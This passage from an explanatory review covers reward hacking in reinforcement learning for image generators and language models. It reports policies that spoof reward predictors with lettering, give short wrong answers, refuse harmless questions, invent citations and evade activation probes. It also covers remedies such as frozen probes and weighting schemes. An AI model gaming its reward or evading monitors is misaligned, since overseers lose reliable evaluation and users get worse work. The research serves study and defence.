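A trick like this can spread between prompts. In another experiment, the starting policy never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. The policy improved on that prompt by learning from prompts with other animals and activities. Training cannot reinforce what a policy never produces, but the policy does not have to produce it for every prompt. A generator that learns to add lettering for "two dogs" could then do the same for "six turtles".

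In that experiment, the pictures came to match their prompts much better, but nearly all of them became cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities may appear more often as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the policy adapted to its predictor without spoofing it, because the pictures did show the animal on the bike.

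Garbled lettering is still a problem in newer generators. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found that some reward models encourage unrequested text in images. They had a vision model check for such text and cancelled any positive preference reward for the images it flagged. Users voting blind rated their version of the generator FLUX.2-dev 69 points above the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons. Their training method had several other parts, so the votes don't show how much this check contributed.

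### Broken objects that still score

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared what different rewards do to the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, which predicts human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that also formed part of the reward in *T2I-R1*
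- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the 1-billion-parameter model's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or ORM, which both reward consistency with the prompt, produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, often duplicated or misshapen. Training on any of the four rewards produced structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

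Most of these faults are probably not spoofing. A warped racket is still recognizably a racket, so a detector that finds one is correct, and the fault is in a quality that the reward doesn't measure. The bear's head is less clear, because a detector that reports both a person and a bear has arguably detected at least one thing that isn't there. Hong and colleagues do not distinguish spoofing from faults that the reward doesn't measure.

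Each reward was tested on whether it could tell an intact image from a faulty one, using 202 pairs that people had sorted. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, which gives training no reason to avoid the fault. It scored the intact image higher in 46 pairs and the faulty one higher in 13. HPS scored the intact image higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, hardly better than chance.

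Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is a concept predictor for the missing quality. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Hong and colleagues tuned the wording of the question on about 200 images. A program collected images the model had misjudged, generated new wordings in response to those mistakes and kept the ones that worked best. With the final wording, the model preferred the intact image in 161 of the 202 pairs.

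They then trained the generators again with ArtifactReward added to each reward. GPT-4o rated the realism of the results on a separate benchmark:

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
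| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The original rewards did less harm to realism than the examples suggest. According to GPT-4o, all four made the smaller model's images more realistic, perhaps because those images were so poor to begin with. In the larger model, HPS and the detector each lowered realism when used alone. Combining them raised realism slightly above the original model's level and improved the match with the prompt more than either did alone. But the combined reward still produced oversaturated colours and broken objects, which neither HPS nor the detector reliably penalizes.

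ArtifactReward increased realism in every row. It usually lowered the beauty rating where HPS was part of the reward, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o is a different model from the one inside ArtifactReward, so the realism gain isn't just a product of ArtifactReward's own scoring, although a count of faults by people would be stronger evidence. ArtifactReward also ranked the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a longer training run could exploit such mistakes.

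### Checking the count with another detector

Many image generators train on rewards from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the objects, counts, colours and positions in a picture. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) gives the usual rule for counting:

r = 1 − |detected − requested| / requested

If the prompt asks for four dogs, a picture scores 1 when the detector finds four and 0.75 when it finds three or five.

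*Flow-GRPO* (2025) describes a generator trained this way with and without a KL penalty. Both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval, which uses a detector to score images. On other prompts, the version without the penalty did worse on all five measures of image quality and preference. On one of them it scored 2.77, while the other version scored 4.01.

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), a later analysis of the same method, found that training reduced the share of images with two or more counting errors from 21.7% to 0.5%. However, the detector that found these errors had also supplied the reward. Much of the improvement is probably real, but this figure cannot distinguish four dogs from four dog-like shapes that the detector accepts. GenEval's official test also misses some counting errors because it accepts *at least* the requested number of objects. A picture of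 six dogs can pass a test for four, although the training reward would penalize it.

Training on a detector doesn't always make images worse in other ways. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports that a generator trained on GenEval's reward without a KL penalty reached 0.93, improved on five other scores, and fell only slightly on a sixth, for aesthetics. Those scores are a useful check on overall quality, but none is an independent count of the objects.

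*D2D* (Yoo, Russakovsky and Zhu, 2025) optimizes individual images instead of training a policy. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and the method adjusts that noise until a detector called OWLv2 finds the right number of objects. OWLv2 gives each possible object a confidence score and counts those above a threshold. This count provides no gradient, so *D2D* replaces it with a steep curve applied to the scores. If there are too few objects, the method raises the scores below the threshold, and if there are too many, it lowers the scores above it.

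The test used 400 prompts, each asking for one to ten objects. A different counting model, CountGD, found the right number in 20% of the original pictures and 44% of the adjusted ones. People then counted the objects in pictures for 50 of these prompts, without knowing which method had made each picture. By their count, 24% of the original pictures and 40% of the adjusted ones were correct, close to CountGD's 22% and 42% for the same prompts. The average error fell from 3.4 objects to 1.8. The number of correct pictures rose only from 12 to 20, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the adjusted noise clearly made the number of objects more accurate and didn't just fool OWLv2.

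This result is surprisingly good for a method that, like the attacks on concept predictors, uses the detector's gradients. Those attacks could change each pixel separately, but Yoo and colleagues could change only the noise that a fixed generator turned into a picture. They also mixed in some of the original noise and stopped as soon as the detector's count was right. When they left out the original noise, the counts improved further but the pictures developed patchy artefacts. Training a policy for thousands of steps changes the generator itself, and doesn't stop whenever the detector gives the right output for one picture.

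*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports notable gains in counting with CLIP as the reward, although CLIP itself counts badly. According to the paper, this is possible because training only compares images for the same prompt, so CLIP has to rank them correctly but does not have to determine the exact number. This works as long as only the count affects the ranking. If the prompt asks for six turtles and two images both show eight, a comparison that responds to lettering would favour the one with "sixx" written on it.

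### Did training create the failures?

A model trained with reinforcement learning may fail because of its reward or because it was already failing before that training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these causes in models that read an image and answer in text. The models' main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on example answers, then continued with reinforcement learning.

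A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the oracle, their name for a reference judge. It received the image, the question, a risk label and a sample answer. Yao and colleagues used its judgments in four measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of final answers that the oracle labels as hacking, for example because they refuse a harmless question.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among questions where the training reward scores the final answer above the earlier one.
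- The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the oracle's score for an answer, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The worse rate is the share of answers whose score fell.

A newly rewarded failure rate higher than the overall hacking rate doesn't confirm that training creates failures, although Yao and colleagues take it as confirmation in the several runs where it occurred. Suppose the oracle labels 40 of 100 final answers as hacking. The training reward went up on 50 questions, and 25 of those have a hacking answer, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, compared with 40% overall. But if the earlier answers to those 25 questions were hacking too, training created none of these failures and only raised their reward.

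The other two measures are better evidence because they compare each answer with the earlier one. With the simplest reward, the oracle's average score fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's answers got worse. The oracle had information about which model wrote each answer, so its scores may have been biased. But a general bias against trained models can't fully explain these results, because a second reward, which also gave credit for words shared with the sample answer, raised the average score at every model size. With that second reward, 26.4% of the largest model's answers still got worse.

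Most of the damage from the simplest reward seems to come from its weights rather than from spoofing. The reward detected refusals by fixed phrases such as "I cannot", and these detections were usually correct. A refusal scored +3 on a dangerous question and −1.5 on a harmless one, while an answer scored −3 and +1.5 respectively. A model that can't tell which kind of question it has therefore scores better on average by refusing whenever the chance of danger is above one in three. In the main training set, 36% of the questions were dangerous, so always refusing would average 0.12 points and always answering would average −0.12, before a small length penalty that favours refusals further.

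A third reward gave a clearer chance for spoofing. It gave extra credit for words that matched a list of things in the image, as evidence that the model had used the image. A response such as "I cannot assist. The image contains knives" can earn this credit without addressing the question. The hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with the second reward at all four model sizes. With 320 test questions, each difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the consistent increase across model sizes makes a real effect more likely.

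When Yao and colleagues replaced the word matching with judgments from Qwen3-VL-235B, adding evidence from the image lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that such evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. However, this test used questions about charts instead of safety, which weakens the comparison. Qwen3-VL-235B also supplied part of the reward and served as the oracle, so some of the improvement may just be better agreement with that model.

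### When the labeller is fooled

In the turtle example, a person can see that the predictor is wrong, label the picture "eight turtles" and retrain the predictor. This doesn't work if the person makes the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Their reward predictor learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera. From that angle, the robot appeared to be holding the object, so people rewarded it.

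The two failures are different parts of the gap between a predictor's score ĉ and the truth c. If ℓ is the label that a person would give, then

ĉ − c = (ĉ − ℓ) + (ℓ − c)

With the turtles, the person is right and the predictor is wrong, so the error is in ĉ − ℓ. More labelled examples or a larger predictor can reduce it. With the robot, the predictor may match the person's label perfectly, leaving the whole error in ℓ − c. A better predictor would reproduce the false label more faithfully. Dividing "grasps the object" into smaller concepts, such as "the fingers touch the object", would not help much either if people judged them from the same camera angle.

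When a model supplies the labels, it can also make mistakes that a person would not. If LLaVA had labelled pictures for a new turtle counter, it might have labelled a picture containing the lettering "sixx ttutttas" as six turtles. The counter could then learn to count lettering as turtles and still score well on a test that LLaVA had also labelled.

In the robot's case, the researchers addressed the problem by adding visual depth cues to the scene, so that labellers could tell whether the hand had reached the object.

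## Missing concepts and wrong weights

Even with perfect concept predictors, a policy can raise its reward while its outputs get worse if the reward omits a concept or weights the listed ones badly. Developers who mistake either failure for spoofing may retrain predictors that were already accurate.

### Why leaving out a concept is rarely safe

Leaving a concept out of a reward seems harmless if it matters less than the others. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined this idea mathematically. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

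J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

Suppose an answer is worth 2 points if it is correct, plus 1 if it is safe, and the proxy reward leaves out safety. For single answers, this does no harm. A correct answer is worth at least 2 and an incorrect one at most 1, so the proxy never ranks a worse answer above a better one. But a policy produces a mixture of answers:

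| | Correct | Safe | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 90% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Policy B | 80% | 30% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Moving from A to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value. The true value can still fall even if safety is worth only 0.1 points. A policy that gained 1 percentage point of correctness and lost 25 percentage points of safety would gain 0.02 points of value and lose 0.025.

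Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose their outputs at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case.) The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy produces each output. On a graph with the share of correct answers on the horizontal axis and the share of safe answers on the vertical axis, policies with equal proxy reward lie on vertical lines, and policies with equal true value lie on sloping lines. Wherever two of these lines cross, moving in some direction raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value.

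The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or that the harm will be large. If safety is worth 0.1 points, leaving it out can lose at most 0.1. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, and suggest ignoring reversals below a certain size. The definition also counts behaviour that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if solving climate change would be better than washing dishes, even though the robot would never learn to solve climate change while training to wash dishes. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues with deliberately imperfect rewards, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

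Restricting the set of policies sometimes helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 points.

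The theorem still holds if we consider only policies close to the highest proxy reward, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It also holds for the set of all policies within a given KL divergence of a typical starting policy, although a tight limit bounds how far the omitted quality can fall. The theorem may not strictly apply to a real language model, which cannot represent every possible distribution over long texts, but a real model could easily behave like policy A or policy B.

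An omitted quality declines most when it trades off against the rewarded ones. According to Skalse and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that optimizing only some features can make the true reward arbitrarily low when each further gain in a feature adds less value and requires giving up more of the others. Conciseness trades off against completeness in a similar way, which may be why judges preferred the answers of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they didn't.

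Wrong weights can cause the same kind of reversal even when no concept is missing. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, rewarding the cleaning robot equally for each room is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, equal weights favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

### How variance changes the weights

The training algorithm can also change how much each concept counts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

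*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the components of a summed reward that vary most have the most influence on the advantage. If the components are uncorrelated, the correlation between component i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation and σ is that of the total. For example, two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage.

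Yes-or-no concepts with equal weights can still have very different standard deviations. A concept present in half of the responses has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for one present in only 1%. The policy therefore learns mostly from the common concept, although the rare one may be rare because it is difficult and valuable.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. In one case, a Llama model answered in simple English and scored 0.99 for the readability of its Japanese. This is also spoofing, since the text contained no Japanese, but the model sacrificed accuracy because the readability reward had so much influence on training. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained Llama model's translations to the starting model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. Two other models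 trained in the same way did beat their starting versions.

The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, standardizes each reward component within the group before summing them. The Llama model trained this way beat its starting version in 68.8% of comparisons. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a similar change kept a small Qwen model's accuracy at its peak, while accuracy under the ordinary sum peaked early and then declined.

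MO-GRPO standardizes each component of a concept-bottleneck reward, which cancels any weight that multiplied it, so developers can no longer decide how much each concept counts. GDPO, a related method that *Decomposer* (2026) describes, avoids this by applying the weights after standardizing.

### How easy concepts take over

A concept can also dominate because it is easier to satisfy. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. The policy had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points, while a correct answer that fails on both format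 and length earns only 1. Once these wrong answers fill most groups of sampled answers, training has few correct ones to reinforce.

On three sets of test problems, average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it, but the equally weighted average of the accuracy, format and length scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4. Yuan and colleagues' own method, AMRP, reached 60.7% accuracy but averaged only 66.8 across the three scores. Someone who valued accuracy, format and length equally should therefore prefer the policy that Yuan and colleagues call a failure.

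However, bad weights don't fully explain the result. One version of DRBO, an older method, gives more weight to whichever rewards are improving fastest. It beat fixed equal weights on all three scores, with an accuracy of 51.2%. The fixed-weight run had therefore settled on a worse policy than it could have found, even judged by its own equal weights.

AMRP adjusts the weights throughout training, giving more weight to a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. AMRP made much less difference when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a reward model called ArmoRM, raising Qwen's overall score from 78.9 to 79.5. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the three scores tending to rise together. Of their experiments, this one is the closest to using a concept-bottleneck reward, but ArmoRM also graded the test responses, so the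 result can't show whether Qwen learned to spoof the scores. AMRP also doesn't check the rewards themselves, as Yuan and colleagues point out. If a lagging concept has a predictor that is easy to fool, increasing the concept's weight increases the reward for fooling the predictor.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains the takeover with a simple model. In it, a guess is always brief but right only 10% of the time, while a careful solution is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, the guess averages 1.10 points and the careful solution 1.01. The paper proves that in an idealized version of GRPO with only three possible actions (the third earns nothing), the policy ends up always guessing, whatever it did at first. The equal weights are at fault, because the policy correctly maximizes the reward they define.

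They then trained real models on maths problems, adding one of two rewards to a reward for correctness. One was for answers under 200 tokens, which can still be correct. The other was for negative final answers, which are right for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. Trust-Anchored Gating is their own method.

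| Reward rule | Solved, with brevity reward | Average tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 4% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4% |

With the brevity reward, most of these policies wrote only a guess, in about nine tokens. They still solved more problems than the starting model, which solved 7.6%, but fewer than policies trained on correctness alone. MO-GRPO did not help, because training still favors the easier of two concepts when both have equal influence.

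Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the negative-answer reward on this model but failed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 4.0% of problems. A small weight can be unreliable because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that none of eight responses is correct and two give negative answers. With a weight of 0.1, those two have a reward of 0.1 and the others 0. Their advantage is (0.1 − 0.025)/0.043, or about 1.7, and it would be the same with a weight of 1. Reducing the weight of an easy concept therefore doesn't change the advantages on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

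Trust-Anchored Gating makes the other rewards conditional on one main reward, the anchor:

reward = anchor × (1 + Σ λₖRₖ) / (1 + Σ λₖ)

With correctness as the anchor and λ = 1 for the brevity reward, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. To choose the anchor, Li, Woo and colleagues briefly train the starting model on each reward alone and pick the one that causes the smallest KL divergence per token from the starting model. They expect an exploitable reward to pull the policy towards previously rare behaviour. This method selected correctness in all their tests.

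These tests measured correctness with an exact check of the final answer or, in a parallel set of programming experiments, with unit tests. If the anchor were a learned predictor, a policy that fooled it would earn the anchor's reward and unlock the others too. The method for choosing the anchor might also favour a predictor that is easy to fool with a phrase the starting policy already uses, since making that phrase more common can require little KL divergence. Li, Woo and colleagues caution that low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

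### Rewarding a concept only up to a threshold

An older approach limits how far training pushes each reward component. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024; first released in 2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward component, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other came from a classifier, much like a concept predictor, that checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question.

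Training on either of two rewards alone made a separate evaluation score (an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity) rise at first and then fall. The value of a reward at this turning point is called its proxy point. When both rewards were considered together, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. Developers who set a limit for each concept separately may therefore choose the wrong limits.

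Their constrained training method uses the proxy points as targets. In one version, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while each reward reaches its target. Training looks for a policy that maximizes

v₀ + Σ μᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ)

where v₀ measures closeness to the starting model, vᵢ is the average of reward i and θᵢ is its target. The weights μᵢ change during training. Each one increases while its reward is below the target and decreases while it is above. If the target is only a minimum, the weight stops at zero, and the reward can still drift past its target as the policy pursues the others. If the target is exact, the weight can become negative and push the reward back down.

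Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improved the evaluation score. They also developed a way to find the targets during a single training run, but it needs repeated access to a trusted evaluation. In the experiments by Li, Woo and colleagues, an adaptation of the method did not prevent the takeover. Qwen3-4B solved 22.2% of problems with the brevity reward and 4.0% with the negative-answer reward. A target also limits only the average score, not how the policy earns it, so a policy could reach a target for "cites a source" entirely with invented sources.

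### When the weights make spoofing pay

When predictors are imperfect, the weights also determine how much a policy gains by spoofing them. Suppose correctness and citing sources each have a weight of 0.5, and the citation predictor can't tell real sources from invented ones. The policy can look for real sources, finding a few and getting more of the answer right, or it can invent as many as it likes but get less of the answer right. The last column shows the reward if developers cap the citation score at 0.4 before applying the weight.

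| Strategy | Correctness score | Citation score | Reward without cap | Reward with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find real sources | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Invent sources | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The cap changes the better strategy from inventing sources to finding real ones. Any cap below 0.7 would have this effect. So would reducing the citation weight to less than half the correctness weight, because inventing sources gains 0.6 on the citation score and loses 0.3 on correctness.

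The cap works here only because inventing sources makes the answer worse. If the policy could add invented sources to an otherwise good answer, it would score 0.7 for correctness and, with the cap, earn the same 0.55 reward as an honest answer. On a question where real sources scored only 0.2, inventing them would still raise the reward by 0.1. The cap also means that a policy earns no more for finding excellent sources than for finding adequate ones. With GRPO, even a small remaining gain from inventing sources can produce a large advantage if the responses in a group are otherwise equally good.

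### Telling the three failures apart

Developers can distinguish spoofing, wrong weights and missing concepts by comparing outputs for the same prompts from before and after training. They first rescore every concept with a stronger predictor and recompute the reward using the same weights. Then they ask judges which output is better overall, without showing them the concept list.

| Failure | Training reward | Reward after re-judging | Concepts after re-judging | Judges without the list |
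|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Rises | Rises less, or falls | The spoofed concept loses its credit | May prefer either output |
| Wrong weights | Rises | Rises | Some improve and others get worse | Prefer the earlier output |
| Missing concept | Rises | Rises | None get worse | Prefer the earlier output |

If none of the listed concepts got worse, no change to the weights could rank the earlier output higher without changing their signs, so the judges must be responding to something missing from the list. For a concept with a negative weight, such as verbosity, an increase counts as getting worse. If some concepts did get worse, developers can fit new weights to the judges' choices, using the stronger predictor's scores. If the new weights predict those choices well, the old weights were probably wrong. If no weights predict them well, the list is probably missing a concept.

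The order matters because false credit can hide a decline. An answer with invented sources seems to have better citations until a stronger predictor checks them. The failures can also occur together, so it helps to measure the size of each. The reward that came from predictor error on each concept is the concept's weight multiplied by the difference between its original and re-judged scores. Developers should also measure this before training, since a predictor may have been lenient from the start.

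Both steps still depend on the judges, who may share the original predictor's mistakes or favour long answers.

The maths policy that Yuan and colleagues trained is a clear case of wrong weights. Accuracy, measured by a reliable check of the answers, fell while format and length improved, so better predictors would not have helped. The English "translation" in Ichihara and colleagues' experiment would fail at the first step, because anyone who reads Japanese would reject its readability score. A lower weight on readability would have reduced the reward for this trick, but the predictor would still have given English text a nearly perfect score.

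## Where concept-based rewards have held up

Training on a concept predictor does not always lead to spoofing. The best evidence comes from Prasad and colleagues, who rewarded a language model for dealing properly with its own false claims. Over 360 training steps, the model improved according to both the probes that supplied the reward and a separate judge with web search. This is a more relevant test than the attacks that some bottleneck classifiers withstood, because the policy had millions of chances during training to find a mistake in the probes.

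### A reward from frozen probes

The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. It answered questions from Longfact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Before training, each answer contained about 65 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, extracted these claims and checked each one twice on the web. Prasad and colleagues kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. About 23% of the claims were unsupported, and they treated these as false.

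Four probes were trained to predict Gemini's judgments from the starting model's activations. A localization probe finds the claims in an answer, and a classification probe estimates which are false. When these two flag a claim, the policy must keep it, retract it or correct it. A correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error without adding a new one, and a retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the right claim.

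A copy of the starting model first screens each response. An unreadable response gets −0.2. A response gets 0 if it is vague, mentions the fact-checking setup or does something other than what it announced. A correction that passes gets the correction probe's score, with a ceiling of 0.95, or 0.65 if a stricter check finds it too unspecific. Retractions are easier than corrections, so their scores count for only 65% as much. Training also subtracts an amount λ from each retraction's score and updates it at every step:

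λ ← λ + 0.2(r̂ − 0.4)

where r̂ is the share of responses that are retractions. When more than 40% are retractions, λ rises and retracting pays less.

The run used 32,768 scored responses per step and almost 12 million in total, about 37 times as many as in a single pass through the medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, compared with $3,800 for the probes. The KL penalty was also looser than usual because training replaced its reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so the policy could drift further from its starting point.

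### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduced false claims by 58%. Averages from their detailed results show where the reduction came from:

| System | False claims left per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 more points |
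| The same, after counting what the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 more points |

The first 10 points are a by-product, because the reward scored only corrections and retractions, not ordinary writing. Another 35 points come from the policy making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after the system inserts a correction partway through. The last 13 points are the false claims that the policy fixed or retracted, minus about one true claim per answer that it wrongly changed.

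Much of the 58% reduction in false claims does not depend on training against the probes. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model already made about 31% fewer false claims. The 58% result also uses the probes to choose one of 32 candidate corrections, but this adds little, since a single candidate gives about 57%.

A more direct test of the reward is how often the policy properly resolved a false claim that the monitor had caught. Gemini judged this with web search. The figures below are for one candidate per claim, without inserting it into the answer, and average three random seeds:

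| Training step | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | 44.4% |
| 300 | 13.5% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

The policy first learned to retract claims, the easier response, much as the maths policies learned to be brief. By step 60 it was retracting more claims but correcting fewer. The rising λ probably reversed this, and the policy then learned to do both. If it had mainly been learning to fool the probes, Gemini's totals should have stalled or fallen while the reward rose. They did fall by 4 points between steps 300 and 360. Corrections were still improving, so the drop may only reflect a shift towards correcting claims, which is harder and earns more reward, but the run ended too soon to rule out the start of overoptimization.

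Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the policy had reduced errors in an easier way, such as by making fewer claims. The trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini chose the trained policy's answer in 508 of 999 blind pairwise comparisons. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and the score on the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, fell by 2 points.

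Training did make the policy worse at keeping true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. The starting model kept them 37% of the time, while the trained policy almost never did. Keeping a claim earned no reward, and the correction and retraction probes were trained only on claims that Gemini had rejected. The main fault is therefore that the reward lacked a concept for leaving true claims alone, rather than that the policy spoofed the concepts the reward did include.

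### Why freezing the predictor matters

The probes read a frozen copy of the starting model rather than the policy itself. Write θ for the policy's weights, h for the activations that a text y produces after a prompt x, and p for the probe's score. The average reward is then

frozen predictor: Σ π_θ(y | x) · p(h₀(x, y))

moving predictor: Σ π_θ(y | x) · p(h_θ(x, y))

where the sum runs over all possible texts. With the frozen predictor, every text has a fixed score, so the policy can raise its average only by writing higher-scoring texts more often. With the moving predictor, which reads the policy's own activations, the same text can receive a different score after the weights change, and models have sometimes learned to evade predictors of this kind.

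Even with freezing, a misleading sentence can produce activations that the probe misclassifies as those of a good correction. But the policy can fool the probe only through its text, which people or a stronger model can read and check.

After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations. They used the probes to choose among 32 candidate corrections or retractions for each flagged claim. About 55% of the choices properly resolved a real error, whether the probes were run on the policy's activations or the frozen copy's, so a deployed system needs only one model in memory. This result doesn't test what happens when a policy is trained against probes on its own changing activations, because training had not rewarded the policy for changing its activations without changing its text.

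They conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for this policy than evading the probe, but think further optimization could plausibly change this. Learning was probably easier partly because the starting policy already produced good responses fairly often. Training compared 32 responses to each flagged claim. At the starting policy's success rates, an average group would contain about one good correction and four good retractions, so training had successes to reinforce from the beginning. By contrast, in the invented example with ten predictors, the misleading phrase was thousands of times more common than an answer that earned full credit without it.

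The probes also stayed useful when they selected among the starting model's responses. The share of caught errors that the chosen response resolved rose from 17% with one candidate to 31% with 32 and 34% with 256. When the model chose by rating its own candidates from 1 to 10, the share reached only 22% with 256. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on such ratings made more false claims than before training, which the researchers attribute to the ratings not distinguishing well between good and bad responses. That run was too expensive to repeat with the final method, so it is only suggestive evidence that the probes are safer to train on than an overall rating.

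The experiment's biggest weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the results. The results show that the policy did not learn to exploit differences between the probes and Gemini, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it learned to exploit Gemini's own mistakes. Web search should reduce those mistakes, and Prasad and colleagues checked over 500 examples by hand, but they do not give an error rate.

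Some of their randomly chosen examples show where a shared mistake could arise. In one, the policy had invented a traffic accident on a particular motorway as a cause of severe blood loss. It replaced this with general causes such as internal bleeding, and Gemini labelled the claim "fixed". In another, the policy replaced an invented citation with a reference to "numerous studies" and got the same label. Both corrections are improvements, but a policy could learn that a safe generality counts as a correction. The stricter specificity check guards against this during training, though its judge is another copy of the starting model.

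### Separating length from quality

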